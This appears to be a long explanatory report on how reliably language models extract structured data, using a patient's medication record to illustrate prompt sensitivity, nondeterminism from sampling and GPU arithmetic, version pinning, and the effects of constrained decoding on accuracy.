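The main tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA) that cover school and university subjects, common misconceptions, mathematics and logic. To check that the riskiest word-level changes left the questions answerable, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 compare 2,400 altered questions with the originals. It found that five had lost essential information. Three human experts checked a smaller sample and mostly agreed with GPT-5.

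The table shows zero-shot results for five of the eight models. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of that kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
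| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Untidy text reduced performance far more than rewording did. Claude Opus 4.5's performance fell most when runs of up to ten spaces were inserted at random points in the question, while paraphrasing hardly affected it. This suggests that the practice should worry less about how colleagues word a prompt than about poorly scanned letters, which often contain stray spaces and misread characters. However, the changes tested were severe. The standard setting for typing errors gave every word a 50% chance of containing one, a rate few hospital letters would match.

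Paraphrasing may have had only a small effect because models cope well with new wording, or because GPT-4o made the questions easier by putting them into standard language. The paraphrase figures are also net changes, so they can hide flips in both directions like those Faghih and colleagues found.

GPT-5 is the exception. Its score fell by 5.66 points under paraphrase, though the size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and describe its results as a lower bound, so the fall is weak evidence of how the model behaves at full strength. It scored 74.0% on the unaltered questions, well below the much smaller Qwen 3 32B at 81.5%. Brittlebench doesn't cover the successors to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and it has no medical task. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) and *Same Patient, Different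 Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) examine rewording in clinical use.

Alterations also changed which model looked best. A single change to a benchmark altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting any swap, even one between neighbours. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B differed by less than two points on the original questions, so a small shift in scores was enough to reverse their order. A buyer can't tell which of two models is better from similar scores on a single prompt.

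### The brittleness score

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results came from the alterations. They mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, and p̄ the average of pᵢ over all questions. The total variance of the marks then has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

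The first part is large if the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second comes from questions the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up each part across the benchmarks before dividing.

The score was roughly one half for most open-weight models and above one quarter for the commercial ones. It is easy to misread this as the share of answers that change. Consider two invented models, each tested on 100 questions:

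| | Always right | Right on half the versions | Always wrong | Accuracy | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 2 | 0 | 99% | 51% |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 55% | 10% |

Model B gives unstable answers to five times as many questions as Model A, yet its score is a fifth as high. Model A makes so few errors that two unstable questions account for half of its variance. The score therefore describes the source of a model's remaining variation, and even a strong model can have a high score. The number of questions with unstable answers is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model.

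Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the second part also includes any run-to-run variation. Estimates of the share due to wording differ between studies for this reason and because the studies use different alterations.

### Does reasoning help?

A model that writes out intermediate steps might recover the meaning of a garbled question before answering it. Romanou and colleagues tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a request to reason step by step. They used the original questions and three damaging word-level changes: typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces.

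| | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

Reasoning improved accuracy but barely changed sensitivity to the alterations, reducing the fall in accuracy by only 0.41 points. The alterations raised the error rate from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it, an increase of about a third in both cases.

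One reason may be that altering the questions also made Claude's reasoning worse. GPT-5, acting as a grader, rated Claude's reasoning steps slightly lower on altered questions, and higher-rated steps more often led to correct answers. The test covers only one model and one prompting method, so a model with extensive training in reasoning might do better.

### Is the scoring to blame?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid scoring has led researchers to greatly exaggerate prompt sensitivity. If a prompt leads a model to write "the second option", a scoring program that looks only for "B" marks a correct answer wrong. Another common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers and takes the highest, even if the model would have written something else.

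To test whether the scoring method explains some of the variation between prompts, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers by the usual methods and also with an AI judge, a second language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and checked whether the response matched the correct answer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more stable.

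This seriously challenges the older results. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of permitted answers, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise, and found even larger gaps when they matched the text exactly. A better scoring program can also solve the problem without an AI judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the program recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and accuracy was as steady with it as with the judge.

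Brittlebench's results are harder to attribute to scoring. Its scoring is fairly rigid, since the model has to put a letter inside an answer tag for a program to extract. But the reasoning test left out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer, and three changes to the prompt still lowered accuracy by an average of 2.79 points when reasoning was off. The same changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results. Unreadable answers may account for part of the difference, although the two averages also weight the benchmarks differently.

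The human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* also weakens the paper's conclusion. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. Correctness depended on the template for the other 27%, and for 48% of the difficult science questions in GPQA, yet Hua and colleagues treat the result as evidence that templates hardly matter. Average accuracy stayed level because gains and losses largely cancelled out.

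Other reassuring results have the same limit. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models 262 paraphrased questions about what to deal with first and detected no reliable change in how often they made a particular choice. An unchanged rate is good news for someone studying a model's general tendencies, but Mrs K.'s doctor can't use it to tell whether different wording would have changed the result for her record.

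### Can an AI judge settle the matter?

When a language model is used to grade answers, its verdicts may also depend on how the prompt is worded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models the same judging tasks, each worded five ways. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Repeating an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Rewording it gave averages of 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence, 0.47 for whether it was correct, and 0.28 for the general quality of open-ended responses. Ten people given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

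Correctness depended heavily on the choice of judge. GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85 and Qwen3-VL only 0.20. Rewording the judge's prompt could also change which model ranked higher. When a judge ranked four models on a set of reading questions, their positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separates the effect of wording from the ordinary inconsistency of language models used as judges. The study gave each of 25 judges every item in two wordings and ran each wording twice. The effect of rewording is a judge's agreement with itself across wordings minus its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points for yes-or-no verdicts on factual statements and by 18.1 points for ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement fell by 3.0 points on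 the factual task but by 18.0 on coherence, so even a strong model may not give steady ratings when a prompt is reworded.

These results don't overturn the averages in *Flaw or Artifact?* Its judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it, which is easier than rating quality or checking a fact from memory. Two different judges produced almost the same averages, and their decisions closely matched those of the human markers. An AI judge is better suited to that narrow task than to rating open-ended quality, where its own sensitivity to prompt wording could be larger than the effect being studied.

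### When the reader is a program

For some uses, even a perfect judge would measure the wrong thing. Suppose the original prompt leads the model to enter Mrs K.'s digoxin as 125 micrograms, and the colleague's version leads it to enter 0.125 mg. These are the same dose, so a judge would rightly accept both. But if the practice's software reads only the number and assumes micrograms, the second entry becomes a thousandth of the intended dose. The rigid scorer is more accurate for this use because the software also treats the two entries as different.

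Brittlebench reports an example from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks that a computer marks by running the model's code. Word-level changes to the prompts cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, and Qwen 3 32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had often copied the damaged spelling from the prompt into their programs, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The computer can't run that line, although a person can see what it should do and a lenient judge might give credit for it.

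## Why can the same prompt give different answers?

Suppose the practice runs the same prompt twice on the letter with two doses of furosemide. The model may record 80 mg the first time and 40 mg the second. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The rest comes from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic and from the provider's changes to its servers and models.

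### Temperature

A language model first gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

Pr(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice. A low T widens the gaps between the logits, so the leading token gets a larger share. The invented logits below reproduce the earlier odds for Mrs K.'s furosemide at T = 1:

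| Next number | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 3.8 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 120 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At T = 1, two runs would enter different numbers about half the time, and at T = 0.2 they would still differ 39% of the time. For digoxin, the odds of 125 against 250 were 15.5 to 1 at T = 1, and a temperature of 0.2 raises them to the fifth power, or about 900,000 to 1. As the temperature falls, runs therefore become consistent much sooner when one answer is clearly more likely than when two are almost equally likely.

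At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always picks the token with the highest logit. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same output.

Models often repeat their answer to the same prompt under greedy decoding (temperature zero), but not always. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent two older models the same prompts 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of distinct outputs by the number of runs. Identical outputs would have given 3% to 5%. At temperature 0.7, the figure was about 99% for both models. Greedy decoding removed most of this variation, lowering the figure to 9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 24% for GPT-4o mini. The measure counts any changed word as a new output, so it is a poor guide to how often the meaning changed.

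### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would add 4 to 1000, get 1004 and round it to 1000. Adding another 4 would give 1000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010, so the order of addition changes the total. BF16, a common format for running language models, keeps only two to three decimal digits, and each logit depends on a vast number of additions.

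Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the change in order from one run to the next to the way a graphics processor (GPU) schedules parallel work. He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, argue that this explanation misses the main cause. They multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got exactly the same result each time, although the GPU did the work in parallel.

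Their explanation is that a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects how it adds numbers. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then combines the parts, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so Mrs K.'s record could depend on strangers' requests, even though no information passes from their requests to hers.

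Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but each token depends on those before it, so one change can alter the rest of the answer.

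The researchers then replaced the routines for the affected calculations with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software completed 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, or 42 after some improvement. Much of the remaining delay came from software that was not yet optimised, so the slowdown may be smaller today.

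### When does a rounding error change the answer?

Rounding errors are tiny, and most have no visible effect. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured them directly by running four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times on the same questions, alongside a varying set of other requests. The logits varied by about the same amount everywhere, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8 (the abstract gives a wider range, 0.1 to 0.9).

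Under the softmax formula, if a token has probability p at T = 1 and its logit moves by a small amount δ, its probability moves by about p(1 − p)δ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same error changes the probability about 25 times as much when p is 0.5. The furosemide entry, at 0.54, is therefore more sensitive to these errors than the digoxin entry, at 0.93, just as it is to rewording.

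Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding noise also matters at temperatures above zero. It does shift the probabilities, but its effect on a single record is probably minor. If random draws already make two runs disagree half the time, moving a probability from 0.54 to 0.56 adds almost no disagreement. At temperature zero, rounding can be the only source of disagreement. Yuan and colleagues show a model that gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one server configuration. Under another configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

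Long answers contain more of these close calls. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a 40-token medication record would differ in about 0.4% of runs, and 5,000 tokens of written-out reasoning would differ in about 39%. Much of the altered reasoning would presumably still reach the same dose.

Yuan and colleagues found both effects when they ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 server configurations, which varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. This was the extreme case, and it amounts to fewer than three questions because the competition has only 30. On the larger benchmark MATH500, the same model's responses diverged at some point for over 90% of the questions, but its accuracy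 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. The two models without a reasoning mode had standard deviations below 2 points on both benchmarks.

Doing the arithmetic in FP32, a format with about seven significant digits, cut the share of diverging MATH500 responses to 2.2%, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues also built a method that stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32 bits, which needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

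### How much do recent models vary?

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent 100 fixed requests to four commercial providers, five times a day on two days. Each request asked the model to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. Between two rounds on the same day, the typical share of requests that returned exactly the same ranking was:

| Model | Identical rankings |
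|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% |
| Mistral Small | 74% |

Exact agreement on a ranking of ten is hard to achieve, because swapping two neighbours counts as a different answer. In an earlier test by Zhu and Zhang, only 78% of the rankings were identical, but 95% had the same candidate in first place. Many of the candidates were also nearly tied. A clear letter should give steadier results than these rankings.

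Stronger models don't necessarily repeat their answers more often. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a configuration named Astra Max repeatedly attempted 29 scientific ranking tasks, and only 27 of 261 pairs of attempts matched exactly. On 27 of the 29 tasks, its attempts still resembled one another more than they resembled another configuration's answer.

When a use needs correct output, a change between pass and fail matters more than a change in wording. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of web-development tasks at temperature zero. Some tasks passed in one run and failed in the other: 11.5% of 980 tasks with the model M2.7, and 12.7% of 820 with GLM-5. These tasks take many steps, so an early difference can lead to larger ones later.

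The instability also tends to concentrate in particular cases. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. *ComponentBench* (2026) likewise reports that the average pass rates of four small Gemini and GPT-5 models changed by at most 1.4% between two runs.

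### Runs, servers and versions

Random draws and batch sizes can change within seconds. The GPUs, number format and server software change when a provider moves or upgrades its equipment, even if the model stays the same. Over longer periods, the provider also replaces the model with a new version.

Zhu and Zhang found little evidence that overnight changes by the provider would explain a difference between the practice's Monday and Tuesday records. For the Qwen model, typical agreement was 80.5% between rounds on the same day and 80.0% between rounds on different days, so almost all the disagreement between days was already present within one day. In a second test over five days, agreement within a single day ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, and nothing they recorded predicted which day would be worst.

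New versions are a separate risk, which users can partly control. A short model name such as "gpt-4.1" is often an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version without the user changing any software. A name with a date, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", refers to one fixed version. Yang and colleagues found that after an update, models can suddenly get worse at meeting requirements the prompt doesn't state. Using the dated name, which is called version pinning, guards against this.

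Pinning a model version fixes the weights but not the serving conditions. Anthropic's documentation, which Zhu and Zhang quote, warns that infrastructure changes can cause "minor differences in observable behavior" under the same model name. Some providers also return a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the setup that handled a request, but it did not reliably indicate whether answers would match. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day, and answers with the same code agreed no more often than answers with different ones (85% against 88%). DeepSeek's code never changed, yet 12% of its repeated rankings were different.

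### What can a user still fix?

Setting the temperature to zero used to be the standard advice, but some leading models no longer allow it. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, software that passes requests to many providers, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request changes the default temperature or top_p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that Claude 5 Sonnet has dropped both settings and will ignore any values a user sends. A developer could therefore leave "temperature 0" in the code without realizing it has no effect.

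Zhu and Zhang found that another provider accepted only a temperature of 0.6. Some requests also failed because they included a seed, a number that makes the software repeat the same random draws. The documentation had described unsupported fields as harmless.

As of late 2026, a user of a commercial service can usually still fix the exact text of the prompt, the dated model version where the provider offers one, and the level of reasoning effort. Even these need checking. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), a provider kept returning reasoning tokens after the researchers requested "minimal" thinking. The practice should save the model name returned with each response, since that is often the only sign that an alias now points to a different model version.

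An organisation that needs more control can run an open-weight model on its own computer, with the temperature set to zero and batch-invariant software. When Zhu and Zhang tested such software with one model, 98.7% of repeated rankings matched if the server handled one request at a time. With eight other streams of requests running, 89.3% matched, close to the figure for commercial services. These results conflict with the perfect result at Thinking Machines Lab, but the two teams used different software and hardware, so a buyer should test the actual system under its normal load. A doctor's practice could at least process its letters one at a time.

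### Repeatable and wrong

A lower temperature can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and counted an answer as consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of consistent answers from 94% to 98%, but its accuracy stayed at 80.5%. At the lower setting, it gave a consistent wrong answer to 18% of all questions.

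The danger is clearer with the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct. The same change raised its accuracy from 61.6% to 64.5%, but it also raised the share of questions with a consistent wrong answer from 7% to 22%. Consistency became a weaker sign of correctness, as the share of consistent answers that were right fell from 86% to 73%. Both models are old, and a current one would make fewer errors, but greedy decoding still produces the same answer each time even when that answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

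If runs at a temperature of 1 gave different answers for Mrs K.'s furosemide, that would at least show that the prompt needs a rule. At a temperature of 0, with no rounding differences, every run would enter 80 mg, and if the practice wanted the long-term dose, every record would be wrong.

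## What goes wrong when the output must be exact?

The practice's database needs Mrs K.'s medicines as structured output because it can't read a paragraph. Structured output is text with fixed fields, types and permitted values that a program will read. The most common format is JSON, which gives every field a name and a value and separates the parts with braces, brackets and commas. A schema lists the fields a record must contain and the kind of value each may hold.

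A model might produce this record from Mrs K.'s original letter:

```
{"medicines": [
  {"drug": "digoxin", "dose": 250,
   "unit": "micrograms", "frequency": "once daily"},
  {"drug": "furosemide", "dose": 40,
   "unit": "mg", "frequency": "once daily"}
]}
```

A usable record must meet three requirements. It must parse, meaning that a program can read it as JSON. It must match the schema, which here might require all four fields, a number for the dose, and either "micrograms" or "mg" for the unit. Its values must also be exactly correct. This record meets the first two requirements but fails the third, because 250 micrograms is the dose the hospital stopped.

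Software can check the form of a record without seeing the letter. An extra comma would stop the record from parsing and a missing unit would violate the schema, so the practice would learn of either mistake at once. Neither check can reject 250 in place of 125, because both are valid numbers. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), which collected doses from American drug labels, describes similar errors that pattern matching misses, such as a maintenance dose recorded as a maximum or an adult dose recorded as a child's.

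A model can also give the right answer in a form the software can't read. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) tested GPT-4o on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and counted an answer only if it was both correct and readable by the program. GPT-4o scored 0% with a plain prompt and 95.2% with an optimised one. This failure is easier to tolerate because the software reports an error.

### Correct form, wrong values

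Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured form and content separately. They gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the response with a reference answer. These are the results on 5,000 text records for GPT-5.4 and for GLM-4.7, which got the most values right:

| | GPT-5.4 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Output obeys the schema | 99.97% | 97.2% |
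| Values correct | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Whole record correct | 48.6% | 52.6% |

GPT-5.4 almost always followed the schema, but fewer than half of its records were completely correct. In one record from a meeting transcript, a model gave the age range of a product's customers as "25 to 35" when the correct answer was "15 to 35 years". The wrong range looks plausible, so a reader would have to check the transcript to notice the error.

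However, the scoring exaggerates the problem because it requires an exact match, so "United States" is marked wrong if the reference has "American". One published schema includes a free-text field for the reasoning behind an answer, and two correct explanations will rarely use identical words. Singh and colleagues also turned reasoning mode off wherever they could. The results show that obeying a schema is much easier than filling it correctly, but 17% probably overestimates how often a value would mislead someone.

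Format failures are more typical of very small models. *VAREX* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, found that they were the main errors in models below 4 billion parameters, some of which returned the schema instead of filling it in. In larger models, the errors shifted to misread, invented and missing values.

Doses seem especially hard to extract. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) tested extraction from patients' own accounts using F1, a score that falls when a model misses an item or adds a wrong one. The best model scored 0.969 out of 1 for drug names, but scores for dosages ranged from 0.523 to 0.751. Hospital letters are usually more regular than patients' accounts, but *Extracting Multifaceted Characteristics of Patients With Chronic Disease Comorbidity* also found that formatting errors and omissions in medical records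 were most likely in dosages. Its model might write "100mg once daily" in one place and "100mg daily" in another, which is hard for a simple program to standardize.

Some apparent errors come from mistakes in the reference data. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model's entries matched a radiation oncology department's routine data about 84% of the time. Human reviewers found that about 7.5% of that routine data was wrong.

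### How constrained decoding works

Software can enforce the form of a record while the model is writing it. The method, constrained decoding, blocks every next token that would break the required format:

1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines what may come next at any point in the record.
2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
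3. The software masks the tokens that the grammar forbids by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the rest, dividing each probability by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It chooses one of the permitted tokens, updates its place in the grammar and returns to step 2.

If Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens, then for each of them

new probability = old probability / Z

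Suppose the model has written the digoxin dose as 125 and must fill in the unit. The probabilities below are invented, and the example treats each unit as one token. The schema permits only "micrograms" and "mg", so their total probability, Z, is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75.

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| micrograms | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| mcg | 0.25 | 0 |
| mg | 0.15 | 0.20 |

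Masking removes "mcg", a common abbreviation for micrograms that the database wouldn't recognise. But it also makes the wrong unit, mg, more likely, because masking never changes the odds between two permitted tokens, which here stay at 4 to 1. For the same reason, it can't shift the model from 250 to 125 when the schema accepts both.

Constrained decoding guarantees that a finished record parses and follows the schema, provided the software enforces every rule in the schema. The values can still be wrong, and a long record can reach the output limit and stop before it is complete.

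A badly designed schema can force a false value. If the letter gives no frequency but the schema requires one from a fixed list, the model has to make one up. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical tests that includes extracting medicines from discharge summaries, instructs models to write "not mentioned" in such cases. The practice's schema would need to allow the same answer.

A less obvious error can arise because the software checks one token at a time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this myopic, since a permitted token may lead to a wrong output. Suppose the schema accepts only whole numbers for Mrs K.'s digoxin dose, and the model is about to write 0.125, with mg as the unit. The software permits the 0 but blocks the decimal point. JSON doesn't allow another digit after a leading zero, so the number ends there and her record gives the dose as 0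 mg.

### Does enforcing a format make the content worse?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and other models. Requiring a specific output format often lowered accuracy on mathematics and symbol puzzles, and stricter enforcement generally lowered it further. On classification tasks, enforcing JSON usually did no harm and sometimes helped.

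Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model produced an answer before working it out. A schema that puts the reasoning first avoids this, as does letting the model reason before the JSON begins.

Later studies tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues used the same prompts with and without constrained decoding on mathematics, science and logic problems. For six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Small models' scores fall most, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests this may be because they need to write out their working, which a rigid schema forces into field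 names, quotation marks and lists designed for software.

Lee and colleagues also tested commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast showed no average drop in performance when they had to write JSON, even when the format was enforced. The 2024 result no longer holds for the better commercial models, at least for JSON. Open-weight models did lose performance, but they recovered most of it when they could answer freely first and format the answer afterwards.

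*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a different pattern in three open-weight models. They answered 200 GSM8K problems in free text, then with a request for JSON, and then with JSON enforced, all with reasoning mode off:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

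Here the request did little harm and sometimes helped, but enforcement lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25 points. Most of the drop came from one old model, so the result is weak evidence about current systems in general. But it does show that developers can't assume the drop will be small without testing the model they plan to use.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement doesn't cause the loss at all. Take a correct answer that the schema permits, and let Z₁, Z₂, … be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step on the way to it. With the same prompt and the same reasoning beforehand,

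Pr(correct answer, enforced) = Pr(correct answer, not enforced) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

No Z can exceed 1, so enforcement can only raise this probability or leave it unchanged. Their experiments with open-weight models agreed with the proof, as enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format stayed the same.

The proof depends on what counts as correct. In the example of the missing unit, enforcement raises the chance of "micrograms" from 0.60 to 0.80, as the proof predicts. But a pharmacist would also accept "mcg", so by that standard the chance of a correct unit falls from 0.85 to 0.80. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it. Lee and colleagues tried to recover correct answers from badly formatted responses, which may be one reason they still found a small loss.

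The practice's database would reject "mcg" and alert someone, but it would accept a wrong "mg" without an alert. Enforcement reduces rejected records but can increase undetected errors.

Restricting the values helped more than restricting the format. For example, when the answer had to be the last letters of four names, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues allowed only four-letter strings. Such restrictions improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. The practice could also restrict the drug field to known medicines, as long as the schema has some way to record a new one.

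In tool calls, where a model writes a structured request for a program to run a function, enforcing a schema does little once the model already gets the form right. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid requests every time without enforcement, but only about 55% were correct, and enforcing the schema changed neither figure. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised valid requests from 84.5% to 100% and correct ones from 52.0% to 57.5%.

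### Twenty fields at 99%

Small error rates add up across fields, as in the earlier case of a letter with eight medicines. If a record has 20 fields at 99% each and errors are independent, the chance that the whole record is correct is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

For 99% of records to be fully correct, each field would have to be right 99.95% of the time, which allows about one error in 2,000 fields.

Real errors often cluster, because one cause can spoil several fields. A model that reads the wrong column of a table may get every dose in a letter wrong. Let n be the number of fields, e the error rate per field, and k the average number of errors in a record that contains any. Then

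share of records fully correct = 1 − (n × e) / k

Field accuracy is 99% in every row of this table:

| How the errors fall in 20-field records | k | Records fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same record | 1 | 80% |
| Independently | 1.1 | 82% |
| Five to a record | 5 | 96% |
| All 20 fields wrong together | 20 | 99% |

A reported field accuracy of 99% can mean that anywhere from 80% to 99% of records are entirely correct, and the practice would have to count correct records to find the actual share. If the errors cluster in a few records, fewer patients have a wrong record, but each wrong record contains more mistakes.

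Asking about each field in a separate prompt can also produce answers that don't fit together. One prompt might return 125 for Mrs K.'s dose and another "mg" for the unit, each taken from a different correct way of writing the dose. Mehta, Pyatkin and Srikumar (2024), in *Promptly Predicting Structures*, found such conflicts when they used separate prompts to ask older models who did what in a sentence. The answers were supposed to be different phrases, but at least 34% of the pairs they compared overlapped. Choosing the most probable set of answers without overlaps usually improved accuracy as well as consistency.

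The same multiplication applies to tasks with many steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without an error falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point but also reports that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. The models were given the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy fell partly because they made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the text. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning mode reduced it.

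A field's position within a single record also affects accuracy, at least for very small models. In *VAREX*, models with 800 million parameters were 2.1 times as accurate on the first quarter of a schema's fields as on the last quarter.

### Long records

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of zero-shot extraction in *ExtractBench*. They gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 35 PDF documents, each with a schema and a prompt without examples. People prepared the correct records by hand, which took about eight hours for each company filing. In the table, output that breaks the schema scores zero on every field.

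| Documents | Fields in schema | Length of correct record, in tokens | Output obeys schema | Fields correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 900 | 67% | 56% |
| Sports results | 12 | 3,400 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Résumés | 31 | 3,200 | 62% | 18% |
| Research papers | 16 | 25,400 | 39% | 21% |
| Company filings | 369 | 24,400 | 0% | 0% |

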